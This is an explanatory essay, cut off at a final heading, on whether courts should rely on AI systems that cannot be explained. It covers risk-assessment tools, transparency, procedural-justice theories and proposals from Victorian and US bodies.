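# Should Courts Use AI Systems That Cannot Be Explained?

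## What makes an AI system unexplainable, and why courts give reasons

Courts in many countries now use artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the tools do clerical jobs, such as turning the recording of a hearing into text. Others produce material that can affect the outcome of a case, such as a forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend or a draft of the judgment. Often neither the judge nor the parties can follow how such a tool gets from its input to its output. A tool like this is an opaque system, whatever makes it hard to follow. Judges normally have to give reasons for their decisions. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a court can do that properly while relying on an opaque system.

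Courts' use of AI is at an early stage in most places but growing. In Australia, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Current and emerging uses of AI in courts and tribunals* counts 160 AI tools in courts and tribunals internationally. It found no evidence that Victoria's own judges use AI to reach or justify decisions. The head of civil justice in England and Wales expects AI to be used in every aspect of lawyers' and judges' work, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026). Judges sometimes use AI before a policy on it is final. In South Africa, a judge had ChatGPT reconcile car payments while the judiciary's AI policy was still a draft, as Mawson (2026) reported in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*.

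### What courts use AI for

People the Victorian commission consulted thought a tool's risk grows as its use comes closer to the judge's decision. Transcription is far from that decision. Victoria's County Court tried speech-to-text software in four courtrooms during 2025, and about eight judicial officers at the Magistrates' Court tested a similar program. Of those users, 38 per cent (presumably three people) found its accuracy unsatisfactory, and someone still had to identify the speakers.

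Listing and allocation, which determine when a case is heard and by which judge, look just as clerical but have caused more trouble. Poland assigns judges to cases through a computer system whose source code the authorities have not published. The Victorian Law Reform Commission reports that the system once gave 56 cases to a single judge while others got few or none, and that litigants have challenged the system in court. Scottish Legal News, in *England* (2026), reported government plans to test AI in England that identifies criminal cases ready for trial, along with tools for legal research and the analysis of case material.

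Singapore offers the public a research tool called Pair Search, which covers legislation, government records and Supreme Court cases. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Judges in England and Wales can use Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise long documents. At the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart, a more specialised assistant called OLGA helps judges and clerks sort and search thousands of claims over diesel emissions, many of them more than 100 pages long.

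Other tools predict something about the person or the case. A risk assessment tool estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or to miss court, and judges or parole boards consult the estimate. COMPAS, a commercial product, does this for sentencing in the United States. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) reports that Sweden uses a tool called OxRec to predict reoffending by prison inmates. The paper also describes ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges that analyses case law and can predict how a case will end.

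Some judges have used AI to help prepare judgments. The District Court of Rotterdam has run a pilot in which a language model helps judges write criminal verdicts. In April 2026, the Chancellor of the High Court described a narrower use in England, where the judge writes the judgment in the ordinary way and the tool then suggests an anonymised version (*Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench*, New Law Journal, 2026). A judge in Quebec used AI to write a judgment, which cited cases that do not exist (Lee, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, 2026).

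The most extensive use of AI in courts is to automate decisions. Local courts in Argentina use an AI tool to issue rulings in tax foreclosure cases, and China's "Smart Court" system automates some judgments. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in October 2026, allows AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them.

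### Three causes of opacity

Suppose a risk assessment tool scores a defendant at 8 out of 10, and he thinks the score is wrong. If the tool is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly, he can check the score by hand. The model might add two points for each missed court date, one for being under 25, and points for a few other factors. He may find that a clerk has entered a missed court date belonging to another man with the same name. Complexity, commercial secrecy or his own lack of technical knowledge can each prevent this check, and each requires a different remedy.

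People usually call AI a "black box" because of its complexity. A language model breaks a text into short pieces, converts them to numbers and passes the numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Training, not a programmer, sets the values used in the arithmetic, and no single value stands for a legal rule or a fact about the case. So even the engineers who built the model cannot simply look at the values to see why it produced a given output. Metikoš and Van Domselaar add that a model may depend on correlations that make no intuitive sense, treat similar cases very differently, or keep changing as it takes in new data. They also note that older, rule-based software can become impossible to follow if it has enough rules.

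A commercially secret system is one that its provider could at least partly explain but refuses to, for business reasons. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Opportunities and risks of AI* lists this refusal alongside the technical black box as a common barrier to explaining AI in court. The distinction between secrecy and technical opacity matters for risk assessment because the tools that criminal courts use are usually much simpler than modern neural networks. Australian authorities have used VERA-2R to assess the risk of terrorism offences, and critics have called it opaque partly because the public has no open access to it. COMPAS drew the same complaint, and its secrecy was at issue in *State v. Loomis*, the best-known American case on the subject.

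The last cause is the reader's lack of technical expertise. Most defendants, defense lawyers and judges cannot audit software. Legal scholars use the term "transparency fallacy" for the belief that giving people information about an algorithm is enough to let them protect themselves.

Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy but not of complexity. If the defendant's score comes from a points table that a company has kept secret, ordering the company to produce the table solves his problem more or less completely. Several developers publish all the numbers that make up their language models, but a litigant cannot learn from them why the model summarised his evidence as it did. For that he needs either a technique that extracts an explanation from the model or a simpler model in its place. Where the obstacle is lack of knowledge, disclosure helps a litigant who can pay an expert to study the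 material, but does little for one who cannot. Metikoš and Van Domselaar point out that a company under investigation for fraud can hire such help far more easily than a person disputing a welfare decision.

These causes also overlap. A company may keep secret a model that is too complex to follow anyway, so a court could order disclosure and still not understand how the model works. The order may still be worth making, because test results, training data and known error rates can be useful to people who cannot follow the model's calculations.

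### An explanation is not a reason

In this debate, an explanation is an account of how an AI system produced an output. It can be general or specific. A general explanation describes the whole system, including what data it takes in, how its developers tested it, and how often it errs. The makers of ADELE provide this kind, but the system cannot show how it reached a particular prediction. A specific explanation concerns one output. INACIA, a Brazilian system, uses a language model to sort cases by whether they have a basis in law, and its developers instruct it to give grounds for each classification.

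General and specific explanations support different complaints. The defendant with the score of 8 might learn from a general explanation that the tool performs badly on people his age, and argue that the court should not use it at all. Only a specific explanation would show him that the tool counted a missed court date that wasn't his.

A specific explanation may also be false. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output, and merely plausible if it names factors that could have. When a language model explains its own classification, a reader cannot tell from the wording which kind of explanation it is. How far technical methods can solve this problem is contested.

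A court's reasons are the legal and factual justification for its decision, and they need not describe what caused it. If a defendant's risk score went up because of his postcode, citing the postcode could be a faithful explanation of the score, but it would not justify keeping him in prison. Conversely, a judge may write that a sentence reflects the gravity of the offence when her mood also played a part. Her reasons might still be sound, and an appeal court will examine them without asking about her mood.

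Some philosophers conclude from this that critics hold machines to a double standard. Metikoš and Van Domselaar discuss a 2019 article by Zerilli and colleagues, who observe that litigants contest a judge's written reasons and that nobody inspects her brain. By this argument, it should be enough for a judge to justify relying on the tool. The comparison is partly fair, but a judge who writes "the tool rates him as high risk" has not given the defendant a reason he can answer unless she can also say why the rating should be believed.

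### What reasons are for

Litigants have a right to a reasoned judgment under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights expects national courts to address arguments that could decide the case, but not every argument, and it accepts brief reasons where the context makes the decision clear. Juries in common-law countries usually convict without giving reasons. Requiring full reasons at every step of an AI-assisted decision would therefore go beyond what human courts do now. Giving reasons has five functions.

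1. Correcting errors. A judge who has to write out the steps of an argument may notice that one of them fails. The parties can also point to a wrong date or a misread statute, which they could not do if they had only the result.

2. Enabling appeal. The losing side needs to know why it lost in order to judge whether an appeal is worth the money. The higher court then needs something to review besides the outcome.

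3. Respecting the person judged. By giving reasons, a court treats the litigant as someone who can understand the decision and answer it, and shows that it listened. This matters even where the decision is right and nobody means to appeal.

4. Guiding later cases. Other judges follow a decision, or distinguish it, by looking at its reasons. People who never go near a court use them to work out what the law requires.

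5. Allowing public scrutiny. Judges hold great power, and in many countries nobody elects them. Published reasons allow journalists, scholars and other citizens to check that a court applied the law and not its own preferences.

Functions 1 to 3 mainly benefit the parties. Because functions 4 and 5 benefit everyone else, a litigant cannot waive them. A remedy that satisfies the defendant may therefore still leave function 4 or 5 unfulfilled.

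### Why litigants might be owed an explanation of the AI

Requiring that litigants also receive an explanation of the AI tool goes further than requiring judges to give reasons. Metikoš and Van Domselaar see the purpose of this explanation as contestability, an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision or the output behind it. They find different reasons to value contestability in utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories of fair procedure.

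The utilitarian answer comes from the law-and-economics tradition of Richard Posner, who held that legal procedure should minimise the sum of the cost to society of wrong decisions and the direct cost of running the courts. On this view, an explanation is worth providing if the errors it helps to catch would cost more than the explanation does. AI may reduce the direct cost by saving judges' time, but a flaw in a widely used tool will affect many more cases than one bad judge could hear. A utilitarian would probably require explanations in a case that sets an important precedent and skip them for traffic fines, though critics reply that many small errors add up. If the savings were large enough, a utilitarian could accept a tool that is both opaque and sometimes wrong.

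Rights-based theorists reject that trade-off. For Ronald Dworkin, a person with the law on his side is entitled to win even if society as a whole loses by it, and a wrong judgment does him a moral harm that savings elsewhere cannot offset. Dworkin did not claim a right to the most accurate procedure possible, and he left democratic politics to decide how much to spend on avoiding mistakes. Dignitarian theorists, such as Jeremy Waldron, also speak of rights, but they value the process where Dworkin is concerned with outcomes. They hold that a litigant should take part in the proceedings as a rational agent, rather than be treated as an object. On this view, an explanation has value even if it changes nothing. It also need not be strictly faithful to how the system works, so long as it gives the litigant something to argue with. The danger is that a profiling tool could discriminate by ethnicity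 but come with an innocent-sounding explanation, and the litigant would contest that explanation in vain.

Relational theorists start from how public institutions treat actual people, who differ in education, money and confidence. They draw on psychological research, notably by Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, in which people cared about fair treatment whether or not they won. On this account, a litigant needs "voice", a real hearing for her views, so she must be able to understand the explanation she is given. Telling a benefits claimant that a neural network processed her file as tokens is accurate but doesn't help her. The relational view has a similar weakness to the dignitarian one, since a court could make people feel respected by giving them a friendly but untrue account of the tool.

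| Account | What contesting the AI achieves | Must the explanation be faithful? | Accept a less accurate model that people can follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Fewer costly errors | Yes, if it is to catch errors | Only if total costs do not rise |
| Rights-based (Dworkin) | Protects the right to a correct decision | Yes, for the same purpose | No, if wrong decisions become more likely |
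| Rights-based (dignitarian) | Participation as a rational agent | No, a plausible one can do | Not required |
| Relational | Voice and equal standing | No, but it must be understandable | Not required |
| Metikoš and Van Domselaar's proposal | A challenge that can actually succeed | Yes | Sometimes |

Metikoš and Van Domselaar build on the relational theory because it takes unequal litigants seriously, and they add that litigants must be able to contest decisions effectively. They argue that litigants should therefore get specific and faithful explanations from interpretable models. Otherwise, they warn, explanations become "procedural sedatives", which calm people while the errors continue. This conclusion does not obviously follow from relational theory, which by their own account can do without faithfulness. They require faithfulness because, like Posner and Dworkin, they care about correct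 outcomes. In terms of the list above, they want functions 1 and 3 together. That seems reasonable, but as they acknowledge, a strict demand for interpretable models could shut language models out of legal proceedings altogether. They also note that interpretable models are sometimes just as accurate as opaque ones, so any loss of accuracy will vary from one use to another.

### The question and the four views

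Many people who are uneasy about courts using opaque or commercially secret systems would still allow it on one of two conditions. The accountability exception allows an opaque tool where a human is wholly accountable for the decision, and the review exception allows one where the affected person has a quick route to a human decision-maker. Either condition might make up for the missing explanation, or only appear to, depending on which of the five functions it serves in practice.

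There are four competing views on whether courts should use AI systems that cannot be explained. One is that the need for an explanation depends on the use, so a court may require little explanation of a transcription program but a great deal of a risk score. Another is that courts should exclude opaque and commercially secret systems because nobody can properly challenge their output. A third is that AI should not decide cases even if its decisions can be explained perfectly, because judgment is a task for humans. The fourth is that tested results matter more than explanations, so courts are justified in using a tool that has been shown to make them more accurate or consistent, even if nobody can follow how it works.

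## The view that the need for explanation depends on the use

A January 2025 submission to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's inquiry into AI in courts sets out this view, along with the accountability and review exceptions. Researchers at UNSW Law & Justice (2025), part of the University of New South Wales, wrote it on their own behalf, not the university's.

### What the UNSW researchers proposed

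They say that courts should not normally use AI systems that "lack some form of explainability", and that the type of explainability a court needs will depend on the context. Using such a system "may be acceptable" where "a human is entirely accountable for the output of an AI system", or where a person has a "simple, accessible and quick way" to take the output to a human for review. But they say courts should not use systems that are unable to provide an explanation, or whose creators resist providing one "for commercial purposes".

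Because the word "or" links the exceptions, a court with an accountable judge would not also have to offer a quick review. The accountability exception is still demanding, since it requires the human to answer for the tool's output as well as for the decision. A judge who signs an order after reading a faulty AI summary is already accountable for the order. Under the exception, she would also have to answer for the summary's mistakes, including the omission of a statement she never knew about. The researchers do not say how anyone would hold her to that, or how fast a review has to be to count as quick.

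Proponents of this view define explanation broadly. An explanation may concern a single decision, how developers trained the model, or how the model is operating now. An audit of past results counts, as does a counterfactual explanation, which shows why the system treated two similar cases differently. Explanations also serve different purposes, so one that shows a litigant who is responsible for an output may not help him challenge it.

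The researchers treat telling people that a court uses AI as a separate matter. They say courts should always do this, even when the AI is used for filing, though a general notice of the type of system and where it operates is enough. They also want quick human review for administrative uses of AI, because these affect access to justice. Taken literally, this would put every administrative tool under the review exception, so the general rule would never require courts to explain any of them. But the researchers also recommend that anyone affected by a decision be able to get enough information to query or challenge it, so quick review can reduce what a court has to explain but can't remove the requirement entirely.

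### Do the exceptions contradict the exclusion?

Suppose a judge uses a language model to summarise evidence, and nobody can say why it left out a particular document. The exceptions seem to allow this if she is entirely accountable for the summary, but the exclusion seems to forbid it because the system cannot explain what it did.

The exclusion comes after the exceptions and drops the word "generally", which both weigh against reading it as a restatement of the general rule with the exceptions still in force. That reading would remove the conflict, but it would also allow a commercially secret tool whenever a judge took responsibility for it, which would make the words about commercial purposes almost redundant.

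A better reading relies on the phrase "some form of explainability". The exceptions would cover systems that lack the form of explanation a use would normally call for but have another form, and the exclusion would cover systems for which no explanation at all is available. The researchers define explanation so widely that the language model is not excluded, since its developers can describe how they trained it and the court can test how often its summaries leave things out. A risk tool whose vendor refuses to reveal anything is excluded, however accountable the judge is.

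The researchers thus treat complexity and secrecy differently, which is fair because a vendor who keeps a formula secret could explain it at any time. They do not state this reasoning, but it makes the passage consistent. It leaves open what a court should do about a vendor who publishes error rates but hides the formula.

The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals* repeats the exclusion almost word for word but omits the exceptions, so the researchers appear to support an outright ban. It also lists the exclusion among advice on AI decision-making tools, although the researchers were writing about any AI system a court might use.

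### What the commission did with the submission

The commission's eight recommended principles do not include the exclusion. Principles 4 and 8 bear most directly on explanation and human control. Under Principle 4, a court that uses AI to make or "materially influence" a decision should notify anyone whose rights the decision significantly affects, give them clear information that lets them understand it, and have a process for human oversight. Courts should also uphold people's right to assess and challenge AI evidence or outputs. Under Principle 8, courts should have human oversight of their AI systems generally, with testing before use and monitoring afterwards, at a level that depends on the use and its risks.

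The commission reasoned that a person may find a decision harder to challenge if he does not know that AI played a part, if nobody can tell how the tool reached its result, or if no human oversees it. Notice, information and oversight in Principle 4 each address one of these problems.

The researchers would let an accountable human or a quick review stand in for an explanation, while under Principle 4 the litigant should get both information and human oversight. But the information only has to make the decision understandable, and a judge's ordinary reasons might do that without explaining how the AI works. The right to challenge AI outputs requires more, but it may be hard to use. The commission cites the Law Commission of Ontario, which found that even the best-resourced litigants would struggle to examine a tool's training data, variables, code and accuracy.

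The commission also recommends banning AI for judicial decision-making, which would limit any decisions AI made to administrative ones, such as listing. It advises caution there too, because of the risk of bias and the lack of explainability.

### Who decides how much explanation is enough

Deeks, in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), would let judges decide how much explanation each use requires, which neither the researchers nor the commission set. Judges would do this as in the common law, where courts decide one dispute at a time and later courts refine the rule. A judge faced with an AI tool would ask who needs the explanation, how simple it must be, and whether it should cover the whole system or one result. Deeks says judges should aim for explanations that suit their audience and help people find errors and biases.

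In bail and sentencing, a judge deciding whether to trust a risk tool may want a general explanation, and the defendant a specific one. Deeks suggests that both might benefit from changing the inputs and seeing how the score changes. For example, a defendant who scored 8 could remove a missed court date and run the tool again. If the score fell to 6, he would know that the missed date had raised his score, without seeing the formula. If a vendor claims a trade secret, Deeks thinks the court could issue a protective order or have someone build a simpler model that imitates the secret one.

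Deeks accepts that her method would at first be less predictable than a statute. In 2019 she was puzzled that criminal courts had not begun to insist on explanations, and she suggested that the likely causes included trade secrets and judges' lack of confidence with the technology. Sentencing raises a further difficulty, because the judge who decides whether an explanation is good enough may also be the one who wants to use the tool.

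Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy as the belief, among people subject to a decision, that whoever holds power over them exercises it rightfully. Accuracy alone does not produce this belief, because a correct result that nobody can follow still looks arbitrary. Abiri therefore counts opacity as a defect in legitimacy, whether it comes from complexity or secrecy, but does not ask for every output to be explained in full detail.

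Abiri proposes substitutes for cases where nobody can feasibly explain each decision. The institution would publish stable principles on what the system is meant to do and what it will not do. When a decision has serious consequences, the institution would send a short letter giving the reasons in plain language. It would also offer a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. Abiri mostly discusses online platforms and government agencies, but a small-claims court could do all of this.

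The proposal is stricter than the UNSW review exception because it requires published principles and reasons as well as a second look. Abiri also wants reviewers to have whatever information they need for a real second look, which may include material about the model. Someone must therefore be able to explain the tool, at least to the reviewer. But like relational theories of fair procedure, the proposal does not rule out an account that reassures people but is untrue.

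### Can an accountable human replace an explanation?

A losing party generally cannot sue a judge for getting a case wrong. Judges answer for their decisions mainly by giving reasons and facing appeals. The accountability exception, which accepts accountability in place of an explanation, is therefore partly circular, because a judge who relies on an output she cannot explain may be unable to give those reasons. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* similarly warns that judges who rely on AI to decide cases may be less able to give reasons, because the tool is secret or because they do not understand it.

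The exception works better where the judge's reasons do not depend on the tool. Representatives of the Supreme Court of Victoria told the commission that the court's reasons "stand on their own" and that an appeal can correct any error in them. They would not support restricting or disclosing AI use that merely supports a decision. If the reasons are independent of the tool, later courts can follow them (function 4) and the losing side can appeal against them (function 2) without knowing that AI was used.

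Correcting errors (function 1) is harder. Suppose an AI summary leaves out a letter that gives modest support to a tenant's account, and the judgment never mentions it. Since a court need not address every argument, the judge will seem to have decided that the letter did not matter, and an appeal court may let the omission pass. Accountability gives the judge a motive to prevent this, but she also needs something to check the output against. She can check a summary against the evidence, but she cannot check a risk score this way because it is a prediction.

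Chief Justice Richard Niall acknowledged the difficulty in a speech that the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) published in May. He said that most users will have at best a "rudimentary understanding" of how the tools work, yet lawyers and judges remain personally responsible. His court's trials have moved towards tasks that do not need complete accuracy, and tasks whose output is easy for a human to check. That seems a sensible way to choose uses, because it picks those for which a judge can take real responsibility, although she may not actually check the output.

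An accountable judge also partly secures respect for the person judged (function 3). The litigant is heard by someone who has to consider his arguments, but he cannot answer a factor from the tool that nobody mentions. Public scrutiny (function 5) suffers most. A tool that overrates the risk posed by young men may do so in thousands of cases before hundreds of judges. Because each judge is accountable only for her own decisions, no judge is accountable for the overall pattern.

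Deeks offers a reason to doubt that a judge's accountability should replace explanation. She thinks judges who see an explanation may question a tool more and be less prone to automation bias. If she is right, a court that drops the explanation because the judge is accountable removes something that helps the judge do the job.

### Can a quick review replace an explanation?

Whether a reviewer needs an explanation of the AI depends on what she does. A reviewer who decides the matter afresh from the evidence can ignore the AI, so she needs no explanation of it. But if she only asks whether the output was acceptable, she needs to know something about how the tool reached it. The UNSW wording covers both kinds of review.

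When a person asks for a fresh decision, a human listens to him (function 3) and can correct the error in his case (function 1). If she gives reasons, he can take them to a higher court (function 2). But he will ask only if he suspects that something is wrong. Without an explanation, the defendant with another man's missed court date on his record may not know there is anything to review.

Even if reviewers caught every error that people brought to them, which is far from certain, review would do little to guide later cases (function 4) or support public scrutiny (function 5). If most people never ask for a review, most outcomes will have no human reasons behind them. A reviewer who changes a result without explaining why leaves nothing for other courts to follow. Abiri recommends a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. That would help journalists and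 researchers spot patterns, but lawyers who want to know what the law requires would still need published reasons.

### Six uses compared

How well the exceptions work depends a good deal on whether a human has something to check the output against.

| Use | What a human can check the output against | Explanation to ask for | Is an accountable human enough? | Is a quick review enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
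| Transcription | The recording | General: error rates, including for different accents | Yes, if someone listens to disputed passages | Yes, a party can ask for a correction |
| Case listing | The listing criteria, if the court has published them | General: the criteria. Specific: on request | No, public scrutiny (5) stays unmet | Yes for one bad date, no for a skewed pattern |
| Evidence summary | The evidence | General: how often the tool omits or invents things | Yes, if the judge also reads the evidence | No, if the parties never see the summary |
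| Draft judgment | The evidence and the law | General, but no explanation of the tool supplies the judge's own reasons | Only if she works out the reasons herself | No, the usual remedy is an appeal, which is slow |
| Bail risk score | The input data, but not the forecast | Specific and faithful, plus error rates | Only if the decision would stand without the score | Partly, since a second judge can correct the inputs but sees the same kind of score |
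| Automated small-claims decision | The documents and the law | Specific: the facts and rules that decided the claim | No, since no human has decided the claim | Largely for the parties, if a human decides afresh, but functions 4 and 5 stay unmet |

Unexplained software is harder to justify for case listing than the clerical nature of the task suggests. When Poland's system gave 56 cases to one judge, a litigant could not have spotted the problem from his own allocation. Only someone with the whole list could see it, so neither an accountable official nor a review on request would reliably have caught it. Publishing the allocation rule would help much more, and should be easy if the software follows fixed rules.

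Summarizing evidence with AI is the use that best supports the accountability exception, provided that the judge does not substitute the summary for the evidence. The Supreme Court of Victoria's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers* (2026) allows judges to use AI for summaries and chronologies, but still requires them to read or listen to the evidence and submissions when a decision calls for it.

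The reasoning in an AI-drafted judgment is on the page, where the judge can check every step, so opacity is a smaller problem than it is for a risk score. But the reasons may not be the judge's own, and a better explanation of the software would not change that. The commission's proposed ban on AI decision-making would rule out AI drafts of entire judgments.

In bail decisions, the stakes are high and there is little to check. A wrong score can put a defendant in custody within hours, and even a week-long review may come too late to save his job. The kind of test Deeks describes is worth more to him than a judge's assurance that she takes full responsibility.

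Small claims suit the review exception best. A customer with a dispute over a faulty washing machine may care more about getting a free hearing next week than about how the software works. The Victorian Law Reform Commission does not recommend automated decisions for now, but leaves open their later use in small civil claims if courts can sufficiently reduce problems such as inaccuracy, bias and opacity. The Commission heard that such tools may fit high-volume, simple disputes where the decision-maker has little discretion. But a court that automated all its washing-machine cases would produce no new reasoning about them, and no one could tell whether the software favoured retailers unless the court published data on outcomes.

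### Is "context" too vague to bind anyone?

Critics can object that a court that wants to use a tool will always find a context that excuses its lack of explanation. The commission heard that some terms in its principles are so broad that they may be meaningless without further guidance, and the UNSW Law & Justice researchers thought principles were helpful but not enough on their own.

Existing guidance gives the objection some support. The commission compared what different places tell judges about using AI for legal research. Utah permits it, New Zealand and Hong Kong advise extra care, and the United Kingdom guidance in the comparison recommends against it. Judges in all these places do much the same research, so the task alone cannot account for the differences in advice.

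The Supreme Court of Victoria guidelines for judges are another example. They draw on the commission's eight principles and restrict judges to court-approved tools in case-related work. The criteria for approving a tool include confidentiality and the reduction of "other risks", but not explainability. The court could therefore approve a tool that nobody can explain and still comply with the guidelines.

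Defenders can reply that many vague legal standards still bind people effectively. Drivers must take reasonable care, for example, though nobody has a complete list of what that involves. The duty to give reasons also varies with the case. Deeks argues that a statute on explainable AI would have to be very general and might not last as the technology changed. The commission declined to list permitted uses for judges because the list would soon be out of date.

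A standard can also come with set questions. Lyria Bennett Moses, a UNSW law professor, prefers such questions to rules, according to UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026). A guide for courts that she co-wrote asks whether the context involves high stakes, vulnerable people, novel situations or strong emotion, and how the court will test the system. A court that had to answer these questions in writing would find it difficult to treat an AI-generated bail score like an AI-generated transcript. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Governance to support AI innovation* recommends a more formal approach, an AI assurance framework through which courts would assess a tool's risks. The commission intends courts to consider explainability as part of that assessment. In May 2026, a committee of Victoria's courts was still drafting a framework for acquiring and using AI.

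The comparison with reasonable care is limited, however, because litigants cannot dispute a use of AI that they do not know about. The reasonable care standard binds drivers because injured people sue and courts then have to decide what it means. Deeks's method also depends on litigants bringing disputes. The commission recommends a public inventory of the tools available to judges, but does not recommend that individual judges disclose supportive uses. A tenant could therefore learn that the court has a summarising tool, but not that the judge used it on his evidence.

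The reply is therefore convincing only if courts write down, before they adopt a tool, what explanation each use requires, and tell the people affected when they use it. Under Principle 4, courts would give this notice when AI materially influences a decision, but the court that used the tool would initially decide whether its influence was material.

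## The view that opaque and commercially secret systems should be excluded

In *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), mostly computer scientists, argue that opaque, proprietary systems should play no role in the justice system, though they accept them for jobs like recommending movies. They also say that any AI used in criminal justice must be transparent, so either opacity or commercial secrecy alone seems to be enough to exclude a system. Under this view, individual courts would not decide how much explanation a tool needs.

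Supporters of this view would still let courts use some AI. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Can courts safeguard fairness in an AI age?* (2025), Moore says courts should use AI if it makes the judicial system more transparent and accountable, and otherwise should not. The article grew out of a longer submission to the research agency of the US Department of Justice, *Response to the National Institute of Justice’s Request for Input* (2024), in which Bliss, Butler and colleagues concede that human judges often decide too quickly and construct justifications afterwards. They think AI could do better because outsiders can check it for bias, but only if those outsiders can see how it works. That condition is too strong, because an auditor can find a racial disparity in a tool's results without seeing the formula, although she would need the formula to find the cause.

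### What they mean by transparency

Moore and colleagues take transparency to mean a clear description of the mathematical and logical methods a system uses to produce its output. The people the system affects and the officials it advises must be able to follow the logic, and independent testers must be able to check the developers' claims. Publishing the source code is usually neither necessary nor sufficient. It would not make a language model intelligible, and it hardly matters for a points table, because anyone can write a program that adds up the same points.

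This is stricter than what Deeks would accept. She suggests letting a defendant change the inputs to see how his score changes. Computer scientists class this as explainable AI, which Bliss and colleagues consider too weak where constitutional rights are at stake. They compare it to American credit reporting law, under which a consumer can correct a loan wrongly recorded as unpaid but cannot question the scoring formula. Similarly, the defendant with another man's missed court date on his record could have it removed but could not argue that the tool gives missed dates too much weight.

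Moore and colleagues want government procurement rules to require transparency. A vendor that refused to disclose its method would lose the sale, and no defendant would have to fight for disclosure later. Vendors could publish their methods and still charge for software and technical support, as some already do.

The group wants regular audits in each jurisdiction once a tool is in use, because the same score can mean different things in different places. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk assessment tool with a published formula. Bliss and colleagues report that among released defendants who scored 6 on the PSA, the rearrest rate in San Francisco was double the rate in Kentucky or Kansas.

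Moore and colleagues would also change what the judge sees. A tool would report a probability, such as a 7 per cent chance of rearrest for a violent felony before trial, instead of "high risk" or "8 out of 10". Mock jurors who saw labels such as "high risk" greatly overestimated the probabilities behind them. The tool should also report its uncertainty, which will be greater for a defendant whose record resembles few others in the training data. If a result is so unusual that people struggle to justify it, Moore and colleagues say the court should not count it for or against the defendant. Publishing the formula does not meet these requirements by itself, so even an interpretable model could fall short.

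### The argument from confrontation

Moore and colleagues call an opaque system "an accuser the defendant cannot face; a witness they cannot cross-examine". Most of the legal argument comes from a paper they cite, *Machine Testimony* (2017), by Roth, a law professor at Berkeley. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, and Roth argues that a machine can be such a witness. The argument has five steps.

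1. Some machine output is only as good as its source. Jurors can look at a bloodstained knife and judge for themselves what it shows. If software reports that the defendant's DNA is probably in a mixed sample, they have to decide whether to believe the software.

2. The source may be wrong in ways that the output does not reveal. A human witness can lie, misremember, misperceive or speak ambiguously. Machines have comparable faults. Engineers at Volkswagen programmed cars to report misleading emissions figures, and a coding error in DNA software altered the match statistics in several Australian cases.

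3. The law does not let the state rely on a human accuser whom the defendant cannot test. The framers of the Sixth Amendment were reacting to trials in which the Crown used sworn statements that a justice of the peace had taken in private. The defendant could not question the witness, and the statement might be slanted or leave things out.

4. Accusatory software can put a defendant in much the same position. The state chooses the software or pays for its development, and the output looks authoritative, but he cannot probe it for mistakes.

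5. He therefore needs a real opportunity to attack the machine's credibility, and an opaque system denies him one.

Moore and colleagues conclude that courts should exclude the system. But Roth explicitly declines to propose a broad exclusion rule, partly because human frailty was a main reason for turning to machine evidence. She thinks the shift has made fact-finding more accurate overall. She takes confrontation to mean "meaningful impeachment", a fair chance to discredit the source. For that, the defense might need to run the program with different inputs before trial, see its earlier outputs, get written answers about its assumptions or, in some cases, read the source code.

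Roth's argument therefore supports exclusion mainly where nobody can provide such access or the vendor refuses it. This applies more to commercially secret systems than to merely complex ones, because a defense expert can run thousands of test cases through a neural network without understanding how it works.

American courts have generally rejected even Roth's more modest claim. She lists rulings on breath tests, DNA results and Google Earth locations, and some of the judges held that the confrontation right covers only statements by people. The right also does not generally apply at bail hearings or sentencing, where Moore and colleagues most want to exclude opaque tools, so comparing a tool to a witness in those settings is a moral argument rather than a statement of existing law.

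The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for US federal courts, agrees that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A note to its draft Rule 707 advises that if nobody can explain how a system reached a result, the court should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. But that party could make up for the missing explanation with validation studies showing a low error rate. Moore and colleagues would not accept such studies as a substitute, because they require both independent testing and an intelligible account of the system's logic. In May 2026 the committee postponed action on the draft so that technology experts could examine it.

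### The argument from due process

The US Constitution also forbids the government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. This usually entitles the person to notice of the reasons and a hearing to contest them. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Rane (2025) argues that AI in its current form cannot guarantee either. Agencies could have disclosed the formulas behind older scoring tools but chose not to. With the largest modern models, even the developers cannot establish why the system produced a given decision, so a court could not secure proper notice by ordering disclosure. Rane concludes that governments should not use such systems to make decisions that require due process.

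One of Rane's two main examples is *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which concerned adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The state had cut their care budgets using a statistical tool whose details it called a trade secret. The court rejected that claim and found the budget notices inadequate because a recipient could hardly work out why his budget had fallen. The tool's designers had discarded more than half their data on past participants and relied on only 733 data points. The state itself estimated that 15 per cent of people would receive too little.

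The Idaho tool ran at least partly on a spreadsheet, so the case is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Once the details were public, people could understand the tool and criticise it. Rane's claim about complex models seems to assume that notice requires an account of what caused a decision, whereas courts ask human officials only for their reasons. An official who consulted an opaque tool but decided the matter herself, for reasons she could state and defend, might still satisfy due process.

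### Why a human in charge does not cure the defect

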